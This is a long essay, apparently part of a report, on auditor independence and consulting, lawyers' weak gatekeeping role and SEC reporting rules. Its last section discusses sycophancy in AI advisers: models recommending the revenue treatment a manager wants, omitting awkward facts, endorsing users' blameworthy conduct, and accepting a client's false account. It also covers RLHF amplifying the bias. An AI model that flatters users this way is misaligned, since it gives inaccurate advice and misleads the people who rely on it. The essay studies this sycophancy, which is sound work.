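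A finance director can cut an auditor's consulting work much more easily than he can dismiss the auditor. He can give the next project to a competitor without having to tell investors why. He can cut a little as a warning or stop buying altogether. He can also reward a helpful auditor with extra consulting work, which he can't do with audits because the company needs only one.

Critics reply that banning consulting would not remove the conflict, because a client that pays a large audit fee can already threaten to take it away. Coffee answers that the auditor has little reason to fear this threat, because carrying it out would hurt the client so much. Suppose that after a refusal there is a 5 per cent chance that the client in the example dismisses the firm and a 60 per cent chance that it ends only the consulting. Refusing then costs the firm an expected $640,000 a year. If the firm made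 the same $800,000 from the audit alone, the expected cost would be $40,000.

This is a good answer, but the client can still quietly pressure an auditor who sells nothing else by bargaining for a lower audit fee next year. A 60 per cent chance of losing $200,000 would add $120,000 to the expected cost of refusing.

Auditors have also disputed that the audit was a loss leader. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the five largest accounting firms hired the law firm Mayer, Brown & Platt, which found that their gross margins before compensation were higher on auditing than on consulting. The firms had an obvious interest in that result. Even if it is right, an auditor who profits from both services can still fear losing one of them.

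Consulting may affect an auditor's judgment even if the client never threatens anyone. Thomas Dunfee, who directed a business ethics centre at the Wharton business school, pointed out that if a firm sets up a client's systems, it later has to audit its own work. Its auditors may assume that their colleagues did the work correctly. Hiring a different firm for the consulting would help with this problem, but cutting the fee would not.

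### Did consulting lead to worse audits?

In 2000 the SEC considered banning audit firms from selling consulting to their audit clients. After the industry protested, it instead required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services. In a Cato Institute article, members of a panel that had studied the question said the SEC failed to separate the two businesses mainly because it had no evidence that selling other services compromised auditors.

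Some evidence supported the firms. In 2000, reviewers examined 37 audits of companies that had also bought services other than tax work from the auditor. They found that the other services had harmed none of the audits and had helped about a quarter of them, which fits the firms' claim that consultants learn things about a business that auditors can use. But the sample was small. If one such audit in 50 were compromised, the reviewers would still have had a 47 per cent chance of finding none. It is also easier for reviewers to see whether an auditor collected enough evidence than to see why the auditor accepted a doubtful estimate.

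Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (2002), used the new disclosures in just over 3,000 filings from the first half of 2001 to compare companies. Those that paid their auditor more for non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed fewer of these signs of manipulation. On the day of disclosure, the shares of companies with larger non-audit fees than expected tended to do worse than those of their peers. The researchers called this only "modest evidence" that investors worried about the audits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*.

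In *Do Non-Audit Services Compromise Auditors' Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) used a sample of similar size and argued that the result depended on how researchers estimate normal accruals. A company that is growing fast or doing unusually badly will have unusual accruals even if its managers are honest, and it may also need more consulting. When they compared companies with similar performance, they found no link between the share of fees that went on other services and accruals that raised profit. They also found no link between that share and meeting analysts' forecasts.

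They also criticised using the non-audit share of a client's fees to measure the auditor's dependence on that client. The share is 75 per cent for a client that pays $50,000 for its audit and $150,000 for other services. It is only 50 per cent for a client that pays $5 million for each, although the auditor has far more to lose by offending that client.

*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied 1,158 companies in financial distress, 96 of which received a going-concern warning for the first time. Auditors were no less likely to warn about companies that paid them more for other services. As with the studies of fee dependence, though, a sample of failing companies is poorly suited to detecting the influence of future fees.

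*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that later corrected their accounts with similar ones that did not, using fee data for 1995 to 2000, mostly from before companies had to disclose it. It found no significant link between corrections and fees for designing financial systems or for internal audit work. Companies that bought more tax services had fewer corrections, while those that bought more miscellaneous other services had more. Coffee's mechanism can't easily explain these differences, since a finance director can threaten to withdraw tax work as easily as any other kind. Tax advisers may learn things that improve the audit, or careful companies may buy more tax advice.

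David Larcker and Scott Richardson of Wharton asked whether an average might hide a problem at some companies. *Fees Paid to Audit Firms, Accrual Choices and Corporate Governance* covered more than 5,000 firm-years (one company in one year) from 2000 and 2001. It found a link between non-audit fees and unusual accounting in only 8.5 per cent of cases, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The companies in those cases tended to be small, with few institutional investors and large insider shareholdings. When Larcker and Richardson instead measured how much of the audit firm's revenue came from each client, they found auditors were more careful with clients that provided a larger share.

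Larcker thought the results suggested that the problem was not systemic and that Congress may have gone too far. But 8.5 per cent of 5,000 is about 425 sets of accounts, and Coffee's theory does not depend on most audits being bad. The figure is uncertain, because a study that looks for subgroups will sometimes find one by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the cases came from companies with weak oversight, where a finance director is in the best position to use consulting as a reward.

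All these studies also measure the fees a client has paid, but an auditor may be influenced by fees it only hopes to earn, and Andersen hoped to earn such fees at Enron. A client that has not yet bought consulting appears in the data to pose no threat to its auditor's independence, even if the auditor is trying hard to win a contract. If many clients were like that, a comparison based on past fees would understate the effect of cross-selling. Consulting probably did not corrupt the typical audit, but the studies can't rule out serious harm in a minority of audits.

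### Bans in America and a cap in Europe

Congress did not wait for researchers to agree. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibits an audit firm from selling the following services to a public company that it audits:

- bookkeeping
- designing and installing financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial work
- internal audit
- management and human resources functions
- broking and investment banking
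- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit

The PCAOB can add to the list of services that auditors may not sell to audit clients. Auditors may still sell tax advice and any other service not on the list if the client's audit committee approves it first.

In 2014 the European Union also capped fees for permitted non-audit services at 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the previous three years. A company that paid an average of €2 million for its last three audits can therefore buy up to €1.4 million of other services from its auditor. Bans on particular services mainly stop auditors from checking their own work, while the cap deals more directly with the threat Coffee described because it limits how much non-audit income a finance director can take away.

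Companies now buy much less non-audit work from their auditors. Coffee cites figures showing that US companies' non-audit fees had stayed at about 21 per cent of audit fees for a decade, compared with the 269 per cent in the SEC's early sample. The SEC changed the fee categories in between and the samples differ, so the fall is less steep than it looks. In 2017 non-audit fees were below 70 per cent of audit fees at the vast majority of large and medium-sized companies in Europe and America. Coffee's conclusion that audit fees would now always exceed consulting fees from the same client holds under the European cap, but not in the United States, which has no cap. His own figures include a few American companies whose non-audit fees were more than twice their audit fees.

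### Consulting for companies the firm does not audit

Three of the large firms had sold or separated their consulting arms around the time of Enron. Ernst & Young sold its business to the French company Cap Gemini for $11 billion, partly because its chairman, Philip Laskawy, expected the SEC's restrictions to hold back its growth. But the firms later rebuilt their consulting businesses by serving companies they did not audit, which the law allows. By 2017 non-audit work brought in about 70 per cent of the revenue of the four largest firms, up from as little as 40 per cent after the Act.

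Such work gives an audit client no consulting business to withdraw, but Coffee worries about its effect on the firm. If consultants bring in most of the money, they will probably choose the firm's leaders, and they may see the audit as a low-margin product that doesn't deserve much investment. Ambitious young auditors will then try to move to consulting.

Consulting revenue could, however, give a firm more reason to audit carefully. If a scandal would drive away consulting customers as well as audit clients, a firm that earns 70 per cent of its revenue outside auditing has more than three times as much to lose as a firm with the same audit practice and no other business. Coffee himself suggests that consultants stay in these firms because they benefit from the name. But a company hiring someone to install its payroll software may not care much about a bad audit elsewhere. If so, the consulting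 revenue gives the firm little extra reason to be careful.

Lisic, Myers, Pawlewicz and Seidel (2017) tested whether audit firms that earned a larger share of their revenue from consulting did worse audits. According to Coffee's summary, these firms did worse audits before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and investors had less confidence in them. After the Act, the study found no statistically significant link between consulting's share of revenue and either audit quality or investors' confidence. This is what you would expect if the harm had come from selling consulting to audit clients, and it is the best evidence that the Act's restrictions on those sales worked. But the Act also created the PCAOB and put audit committees in charge of hiring auditors, and the study can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the restrictions.

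Firms can also get around the restrictions. A firm limited to €1.4 million of other work for its audit client might earn €10 million a year from the same company by giving up the audit. Coffee thought a firm could rationally make this switch. A finance director could then suggest to the auditor that a large contract would follow the end of the audit, and the firm's disclosed fees would look normal until it changed roles.

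A complete separation would remove that possibility. In 2018 Britain's competition authority recommended a less drastic split, with separate management, accounts and pay for auditing and consulting under one "organizational umbrella". The Financial Reporting Council asked the four firms to make most of these changes by June 2024. Under its principles, audit partners as a group should not regularly take home more than the audit practice earns. An audit sold at a loss then reduces the pay of the partners who sold it, so they have less reason to use audits as loss leaders. Ernst & Young planned a full worldwide split but abandoned it in April 2023 after leaders of its American firm objected.

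### New owners and new rules

Private equity funds have been buying into accounting firms. Because American rules restrict who may own an audit firm, the accountants usually keep the audit practice, and the fund invests in a separate companion company that sells tax and consulting services. The fund's money can pay for better technology, but the fund's return depends on selling more of those services. The fund usually plans to sell its stake within several years. It has a reason to protect the firm's reputation, since a good name raises the sale price, but the next buyer may know little about the quality of the audits.

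The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, is reviewing the independence rules partly because of these investments. He denied reports in some newspapers that the SEC planned to weaken the rules, telling a conference in June 2026 that "nothing could be further from the truth" (Ho, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, 2026). So far the SEC is updating its published guidance, and the statutory bans remain in place. Hohl has also suggested that the PCAOB could drop the independence rules it adopted as a temporary measure more than 20 years ago. "They don't need their own rules," he said (Bloomberg Law, *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says*, 2026).

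In Britain, many respondents to a consultation on the ethical standard for auditors commented on the fee cap. The Financial Reporting Council replied that the cap was a matter for the government and passed their comments on, The Accountant reports.

Artificial intelligence is making it harder to tell where an audit ends and consulting begins. Software that checks every invoice for errors might also show that the company pays one supplier too much. If the auditor tells management, it has given business advice, perhaps of a kind the firm would like to sell. In November 2026, the Financial Reporting Council warned that sharing such findings can threaten an auditor's independence, though it did not ban the use of AI (Wraight, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, 2026). Hohl has made a related point about "AI-enabled business relationships" between auditors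 and other companies (Gibson Dunn, *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q4 2025*, 2026).

Strict rules also limit a company's choice of auditor. Hohl described meeting representatives of a company who said the independence rules left them with no choice at all. A multinational that uses one of the four large firms as its auditor and buys prohibited services from two others has only one firm ready to take over the audit. Relaxing the bans would give it more candidates, but would also restore its managers' private means of punishing whichever firm they hired. The company could instead widen its choice by ending one of its consulting contracts before it next looks for an auditor.

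## Why transactional lawyers are weaker reputational intermediaries than auditors

Auditor independence rules do not apply to a company's lawyers. A law firm can advise a company for thirty years, draft its contracts, defend it in court and have a partner on its board. The underwriter of the company's share offering may still ask that firm for a letter vouching for the prospectus. How much anyone should trust the letter depends partly on the role of business lawyers.

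### Advocate, engineer or gatekeeper

An advocate presents the client's case as favourably as the law allows and leaves an opponent and a judge to find the weaknesses. This is a poor model for deals, because nobody fills either role when a company writes a prospectus.

Gilson (1984), in *Value Creation by Business Lawyers*, argued that lawyers create value only if they make a deal worth more to both sides combined, after fees. A skilled negotiator can win a bigger share for one side, but then the other side hires a lawyer too, and both have paid fees to divide the same gains. He thought lawyers create value as "transaction cost engineers", who design terms to overcome obstacles that would otherwise lower the price or stop the deal.

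Suppose the owner of a company thinks it is worth $100 million and a buyer, who expects slower growth, thinks it is worth $80 million. A lawyer can draft an earnout, under which the buyer pays $80 million now and another $20 million if profits reach a target within three years. The buyer will be running the company during that time and could hold profits down, so the lawyer also has to write rules about how the buyer may run it.

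Other terms deal with mistrust. The seller promises that its statements about the business are true and agrees to compensate the buyer if they are not. But sellers usually cap the compensation and limit how long the buyer has to claim it. If disclosing a lawsuit would have cut the price by $30 million, and the contract caps compensation at $10 million, a seller who hides the lawsuit is $20 million better off even after getting caught. The promise then serves, in Gilson's words, "not as bond, but as bait". The buyer needs assurance from someone who expects to do many more deals, and Gilson thought lawyers and accountants could provide it by renting out their reputations.

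For Gilson, vouching is one of the tools a lawyer uses to engineer a deal. The gatekeeper model goes further by making the lawyer partly responsible for the accuracy of what the company tells the public. Coffee placed auditors near one end of a continuum, where the main product is certification, and lawyers near the other, where it is deal design. A lawyer whom investors distrusted could still draft an excellent contract, while an auditor whom nobody believed would have little to offer beyond a legal formality.

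Some survey evidence suggests an even wider gap between lawyers and auditors. The law professor Steven Schwarcz found that business lawyers add value mainly by reducing the cost of regulation, according to Organizations and Markets' *Do Transactional Lawyers Add Value?* (2007). A client who hires a lawyer for that purpose is not paying the lawyer to be sceptical of the client.

### Which weaknesses could rules change?

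Most legal work is private because of the lawyer's role. A board considering buying a competitor needs advice that the competitor will not read. Legislators could require lawyers to certify particular documents, but requiring them to publish the rest of their advice would remove much of the reason for seeking it.

The client hires both the lawyer and the auditor, so that alone cannot explain why lawyers are weaker intermediaries. Clients hire auditors at least partly to gain the trust of outsiders, but they may care much more about loyalty and ingenuity in a lawyer. Lawyers do worry about their reputations, but they can damage them by disappointing management, as Lee (2022) pointed out in *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI's Corporate Governance*, a speech she gave as a member of the SEC.

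One of her examples was a 2021 Delaware case about Boardwalk Pipeline. A law firm had written an opinion that allowed its client to exercise a lucrative right to buy out other investors. The trial judge found that the lawyers had reasoned backwards from the result the client wanted and had given the opinion in bad faith. He ordered the client to pay about $700 million. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the award in December 2022 because the client had been entitled to rely on legal advice. The opinion therefore protected the client, which helps explain why companies pay for obliging opinions.

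A reputation for honesty still helps a business lawyer. Gilson noted that lawyers facing an unfamiliar company often start by asking who represents it, because they assume a reputable lawyer would not take on an untrustworthy client. But the people who ask are mostly lawyers who do many deals, while a small investor will probably never learn which law firm represents the company.

Clients might even want lawyers to refuse some requests. *The Devolution of the Legal Profession* (Gilson, 1990) discusses lawsuits that a company files only to burden someone else, such as a weak claim against former employees that scares investors away from their new business. A company that did not know whether it would sue or be sued would want lawyers to refuse such cases, but once it has a competitor to hurt, it wants an exception. Refusal works only if the client cannot easily find a more willing lawyer,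 and Gilson thought clients had become better informed about legal services and so less dependent on any one firm. A rule binding all lawyers equally would make shopping around less useful, though it would not change what clients want.

Confidentiality weakens lawyers' reputational incentives because it hides what they did. Suppose a client brings a professional firm $3 million in profit, and a scandal over that client would cost the firm $60 million. If one improper approval in ten comes to light, the expected loss is $6 million and the firm should refuse. If confidentiality reduces the chance to one in fifty, the expected loss is only $1.2 million and the firm profits by approving. Confidentiality also hides good work, since a lawyer who talks a client out of a fraud cannot advertise it.

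Legal advice requires some secrecy, but rules determine how much. A US company that changes auditor has to disclose any serious disagreement, and inspectors read a sample of the auditor's files. Lawyers face no comparable filing or inspection. After Enron collapsed, investors sued its main outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, and in December 2002 a judge refused to dismiss the claim. The firm survived, unlike Enron's auditor, Andersen. But prosecutors had charged Andersen with a crime and not Vinson & Elkins, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much clients cared about either firm's honesty.

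Lawyers usually see only part of a client's business. Suppose a manufacturer secretly lends a customer $20 million to buy $20 million of its products. One law firm drafts the loan and another drafts the sales contract. Each document is ordinary and lawful, and only someone who reads both would suspect that the sale is a sham. An auditor who traces the cash has a better chance of noticing.

Transactional lawyers are weaker reputational intermediaries than auditors mostly because of rules and contracts. The client decides how much each law firm sees, and the duty of confidentiality generally stops firms from sharing information with each other without permission. An auditor that cannot get the evidence it needs can refuse to give an opinion, and one audit firm signs for the whole company even if others helped. Regulators could similarly require a lead law firm to read every important document.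 *Multiple Gatekeepers* recommends reforms that would compel gatekeepers on the same deal to cooperate. These reforms would make the deal more expensive because of the extra reading.

The lack of independence rules is the easiest weakness to change. Lawyers' conflict-of-interest rules mainly protect clients from disloyal lawyers and do little for investors, who may be harmed when a lawyer sides with the client. In 2003, Coffee proposed that the SEC introduce a limited form of certification by lawyers and standards of independence. One way to combine them would be to have a separate law firm certify the disclosures. That firm would have less reason to please the managers, but it would also know less about the deal, and the company would have to pay two sets of lawyers. If managers also chose the second firm, it would face much the same pressure to accommodate them as an auditor does.

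### What a lawyer's signature covers

Lawyers do sometimes vouch for a client to someone else, within narrow limits.

| Document | What the lawyer states | Who can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing opinion in a merger or loan | The client exists, had the power to sign, and is bound by the contract | The buyer, lender or other party named in the opinion |
| Legality opinion in a public offering | The company will have validly issued the shares | Buyers of the shares, as well as the company |
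| Negative assurance letter in a public offering | Nothing has come to the lawyer's attention suggesting that the prospectus is misleading | Usually only the underwriters |

Investors can therefore rely on the legality opinion, but few frauds involve shares that are legally invalid. The negative assurance letter covers the matters that usually cause losses, but investors normally have no right to rely on it. Lawyers also generally exclude the financial statements from the letter, which they leave to the auditor.

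In an acquisition, the buyer may ask the seller's lawyer for a similar assurance about the seller's promises in the contract. Gilson observed that this assurance gives the buyer no new information about the business. The lawyer helped prepare the seller's information and is saying that he does not believe it is misleading, so the value of the assurance depends on his honesty and on how hard he looked. Buyers will often accept an opinion from the seller's staff lawyer on matters that require knowledge of the company, but they want an outside firm for this kind of assurance. A staff lawyer has one client and so, like DeAngelo's auditor with a single client, has no other business to lose.

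Accountants gave a very similar assurance until 1971. After a limited review, they stated that nothing had come to their attention to suggest a serious decline in the company's finances since the last audit. Their profession then restricted the letter to changes in specific figures, such as a fall in sales. This made the letter easier to check and gave accountants less to be wrong about. Lawyers kept the broader wording, which is harder to disprove because it concerns what they believed.

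*Certification Drag* reports that most academic writers think lawyers' closing opinions give the other side meaningful assurance from a trustworthy intermediary. Some practitioners, including the business section of the California Bar, worry that at least some of these opinions are an expensive distraction. Their complaint is most persuasive when both sides have good lawyers, because the recipient's own lawyer could often answer the same legal question.

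A lawyer can sign an opinion without first dealing with bad news. *Lawyer Exceptionalism in the Gatekeeping Wars* (Kim, 2010) describes a merger between National Student Marketing and an insurance group. Just before the closing, both sides learned that National Student Marketing had lost about $80,000 in the period for which it had reported a $700,000 profit. The shareholders had already voted for the merger based on the wrong figures. Lawyers on both sides still gave opinions that the transaction complied with the law, and the merger went ahead without anyone telling the shareholders.

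The problem is harder when a correct opinion helps the client mislead people. Suppose a company transfers $200 million of loans to a separate entity, and its lawyer correctly advises that the law will treat the transfer as a sale. The auditor may then let the company remove the loans from its accounts, and investors may think the company is safer than it is. Schwarcz argued that lawyers may give accurate opinions in such cases as long as they do not know that they are helping an accounting fraud. Coffee (2005), in *Can Lawyers Wear Blinders?*, called this a minimal duty and said it took some courage to defend after Enron, which had abused such arrangements. Schwarcz feared that a wider duty would threaten structured finance, in which companies raise money through such entities. Lawyers who had to investigate the accounting would duplicate the auditor's work without the auditor's training.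 But Schwarcz's rule gives lawyers who suspect a fraud a reason not to ask about it, since they could not give the opinion if they knew.

### Loyalty, candour and leverage

Many lawyers reject a gatekeeping duty on principle. CalCorporateLaw's *Why I Believe Professor Kim Is Asking The Wrong Question About Gatekeepers* sets out a practitioner's objections. One is that a lawyer with duties to the public has divided loyalties. Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, for example, called himself "counsel to the situation" and angered clients who thought he should be looking after them. Another is that a lawyer who must answer to a regulator may try to stay on good terms with it at the client's expense.

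The objection about candour is partly a factual claim. Suppose 100 managers with doubtful plans consult a lawyer, who persuades 60 to drop them. If lawyers had to report the managers who went ahead, and reporting stopped half of those, 80 plans would be stopped instead of 60, provided all 100 managers still asked for advice. But if more than 25 managers went ahead without asking, fewer than 60 plans would be stopped, and the duty to report would have done harm. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Managers do already talk to auditors, who have a legal duty to report some illegal acts, but they may tell auditors as little as possible.

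Coffee replied that the duty would give lawyers more leverage. Kim describes a 1981 case, *In re Carter*, in which two lawyers lacked that leverage. The chief executive of an equipment-leasing company wanted to publish only good news and to hide a loan condition that, if triggered, would force the company to stop selling and wind up its operations. The lawyers urged him several times to disclose the truth, but he ignored them. They kept working for him, and at least one helped prepare the deceptive statements. They never told the board, and the company went bankrupt.

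A lawyer in that position who had a duty to report could have told the chief executive that the matter would go to the board unless he published the facts. The chief executive could have dismissed the lawyer, but a replacement would have had the same duty. The threat is credible because the lawyer would have to carry it out. Coffee's reply is less convincing when a client anticipates this and never lets the lawyer see the loan agreement.

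Kim argues that the profession has won this debate largely by using misleading images. People picture lawyers as courtroom advocates and gatekeepers as auditors, so gatekeeping seems foreign to legal work, even though a lawyer drafting a prospectus has no judge to persuade. People also picture the client as the manager across the table, but a company's lawyer works for the company. If the manager is deceiving the shareholders, reporting him to the board is an act of loyalty to the client.

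That argument justifies reporting inside the company. It less easily justifies telling the SEC, because an investigation can cost the company money and hurt the shareholders the lawyer is trying to protect. Some companies would still be better off if someone exposed a fraud early, but the lawyer would have to make that judgment against the board's wishes.

Laby is more pessimistic about lawyers than Kim is. He argues that unconscious bias affects how rigorously "dependent" gatekeepers such as lawyers investigate and what they conclude, so they do worse than independent ones such as auditors. Like Langevoort, he thinks vague laws make the bias worse. If they are right, a duty to report will have little effect on lawyers who sincerely see nothing to report. But Laby classifies professionals by how independent they are meant to be, and an auditor whom management effectively chose may be less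 independent in practice than Laby's classification implies.

### The SEC's reporting rule

The SEC has been trying to turn lawyers into gatekeepers since the 1970s. In 1972 it sued two law firms and three partners over the National Student Marketing merger. It argued that a lawyer who knows a client is committing securities fraud must insist that the client stop and, if that fails, resign and tell the SEC. The organised bar opposed this, as it has most of the SEC's later attempts.

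After Enron, Congress passed section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required the SEC to set minimum standards of conduct for lawyers who represent public companies before it. The standards had to include a rule now called up-the-ladder reporting, which *Should We Trust the Gatekeepers?* (Ganuza and Gómez, 2005) summarises. A lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive. If the response is inadequate, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of outside directors or the full board.

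The SEC adopted this rule in 2003. It had also proposed a "noisy withdrawal", in which a lawyer whose report the company ignored would resign and notify the SEC. The lawyer would not have had to reveal the facts, but the SEC would have known where to look. After fierce opposition from the bar, the SEC did not adopt the proposal. It also did not adopt its suggestion that the company could announce the lawyer's withdrawal itself, much as companies have to announce an auditor's.

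The rule still allows lawyers to disclose some confidences to the SEC and purports to protect those who do. This conflicts with a California law that requires a lawyer to keep a client's secrets "at every peril". A California lawyer who relies on the SEC's protection risks a state court refusing to recognise it.

In March 2022 Lee said that the SEC had never brought a case finding a violation of the up-the-ladder rule in the nearly 20 years since adopting it. She knew of lawyers who had reported problems up the ladder, sometimes prompting internal investigations, so some obeyed the rule without the threat of a penalty. She also thought that Congress had asked for a broader set of standards and that the SEC had stopped after adopting this one.

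*Attorneys as Gatekeepers* (Lowenfels, Bromberg and Sullivan, 2006) found that the SEC brought substantially more actions against lawyers after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But according to Lee, such cases generally accuse the lawyer of breaking the securities laws or helping someone else to break them. In one case, the SEC alleged that a drug company's outside lawyer had drafted sham consulting agreements to disguise payments to investors who had claims against its founder, Martin Shkreli. A lawyer who only notices a fraud and does nothing about it has had little to fear from the SEC.

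State disciplinary bodies have not filled the gap. Lee cites the law professor Susan Koniak, who wrote in 2003 that neither she nor her colleagues knew of any state that had disciplined a lawyer from a major firm for aiding a client's securities fraud.

The rule is hard to enforce because the duty depends on what the lawyer noticed. It applies only when it would be unreasonable for a competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation was reasonably likely. Evidence of what the lawyer knew is usually in privileged conversations, and a report to the board stays inside the company, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the lawyer made one. In Ganuza and Gómez's model of this problem, a court can establish afterwards that there was a fraud and how much checking the gatekeeper did, but a gatekeeper who saw the fraud can pretend not to have seen it. A general standard for how carefully a gatekeeper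 must check may be enough in the model, without the court examining what the gatekeeper noticed. For lawyers, this would mean a duty to make certain inquiries before approving a disclosure, with a penalty for skipping them.

Lee suggested that lawyers might have to follow up warning signs, keep records supporting their advice and show some independence, and that law firms might need quality controls like those of audit firms. According to Cooley PubCo, she also mentioned Coffee's idea of having lawyers certify disclosures, and the possibility of an oversight board for lawyers modelled on the PCAOB.

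She had little time to pursue this, because soon after the speech she announced that she would not seek a second term (Halper, Hogan and Magid, *"Minimum Standards" for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC*, 2022). The SEC does not appear to have adopted her standards or to have brought a case under the up-the-ladder rule since. It has also moved away from the kind of case in which the rule would matter. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 506 enforcement actions in the 2025 financial year, 13 per cent fewer than the year before, and that cases about public companies' reporting have fallen by half under its current chairman, Paul Atkins.

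## Bias towards the user in AI advice and AI vetting

An AI model earns no salary and has no career, so most of the pressures on auditors and lawyers do not apply to it. But bias can arise without a financial incentive, as it did in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's valuation experiments, where agents on a fixed fee still favoured the side they worked for. A model can acquire a similar bias from its training, because developers train it partly on people's opinions of its answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

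Researchers call the result sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for it: the user reveals a belief or a wish, the answer moves towards it, and the answer becomes less accurate or less independent as a result. A warm tone alone does not count as sycophancy.

### A manager asks about revenue

Suppose a company ships a $12 million machine on 28 December, and the customer may return it if it fails a test in January. A manager asks an AI adviser whether the sale belongs in this year's revenue or next year's. The answer depends on whether the test is a formality. This machine is a new design that has never passed such a test, so the company should wait until January to record the revenue.

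Now suppose the manager adds that the company will miss its annual target without the sale, and that December would be a great relief. If the model then recommends December, even though nothing about the machine has changed, it meets all three conditions for sycophancy.

Sycophancy can also be harder to spot. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms, including leaving out an awkward point, steering the user towards the conclusion they prefer without endorsing it, and sounding as certain as the user does. The model might correctly explain the rule on customer tests but not mention that this machine has no record of passing one. The manager would have no reason to suspect anything was missing.

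A model can change its answer without being sycophantic. If the manager had written that all 40 other customers who had tested the same machine had accepted it, December might be the right answer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that models sometimes conform because they are uncertain, and a confident user may well have information the model lacks. A fair test therefore has to change what the user wants while keeping the facts the same.

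### How training can teach a model to agree

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces the bias through a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose which of two answers to a question they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score. The developer then adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how far its behaviour departs from the original. If answers that agree with the user score higher, the model learns to agree more, including on questions no rater saw.

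In the idealised version of this method,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with a mistaken user 60 per cent of the time. Under the usual statistical model of such choices, the agreeable answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than the correction. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. With β at 5, the odds rise about 7.6 times.

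| Chance of agreeing before training | After training, if 60% of choices favour agreement | After training, if 60% of choices favour correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 66% | 3% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. It raises the chance that the model agrees with the user by only a few percentage points when the model was nearly certain to correct them, and by far more when the model could have gone either way, as it could on many accounting questions. Vague rules leave room for bias in human auditors too.

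Raters slightly prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. *PARROT* (2025) reports that an early study by Sharma and colleagues, based on about 15,000 comparisons, estimated that such a match raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether reward models had learned it. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Because the reward models scored correcting replies higher on most questions, training against them does not have to make a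 model flatter users. But a model trained in this way agreed with users' mistakes more often than it had before the training. Commercial developers use their own reward models, which may be better or worse.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because someone who holds a misconception will reward a reply that confirms it. If they are right, training a model on managers' ratings of the advice they received would be a little like letting companies grade their own auditors.

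One remedy is to deduct points during training when a model agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest deduction that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic, but did not test it on a real model. This remedy requires software that can reliably recognise agreement, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied.

### How often models take the user's side

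Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 widely used models on requests for personal advice. On 3,027 general questions, the models endorsed what the user had done 47 per cent more than human advisers did. The researchers also chose 2,000 posts in which members of an online forum had voted that the writer was to blame in a dispute. The models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of them. Given 6,560 statements about harmful, irresponsible or deceptive conduct, the models endorsed the conduct in 47 per cent of the replies that took a clear position.

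Every forum post in the test had a guilty verdict, so whenever a fair adviser disagreed with the voters, it would have looked too lenient. That is unlikely to explain why the models disagreed half the time. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that researchers had set up either to side with them or not. Those who talked to the agreeable model rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right, and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship.

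A finance director has a better reason than these participants to want the truth, because an auditor may later reject the figures, while no one reviews the participants' quarrels in that way. But some managers want protection from blame more than they want advice, and the legal opinion in the Boardwalk case gave them that protection.

The test closest to professional advice is *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which turned 461 Chinese and American court cases into simulated consultations. An AI system played the client and told the story as one side believed it. On average, that version differed from the court's view on more than two-thirds of the facts. The model being tested had ten turns to question the client before writing a legal memo. A panel of AI judges then compared its work with the court's findings.

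GPT-5.5, the best of the 26 models, scored only 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning, but 0.934 for making claims that the consultation supported. So its memos mostly reflected what the client had said and often failed to correct it. GLM-5.1 covered 77 per cent of the relevant facts but asked only 36 per cent of the questions that legal experts considered necessary. Zhang and colleagues describe models that accept a client's theory, ask questions designed to confirm it and then build a legal argument on it. Models also did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or volunteered little, who probably need the most help.

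A low score could reflect poor legal skills as much as bias towards the user, because Zhang and colleagues did not give the models a neutral version of each case. The result for the client is similar either way, since a lawyer who never questions the story will approve a false one.

### How a principal can get the answer it wants

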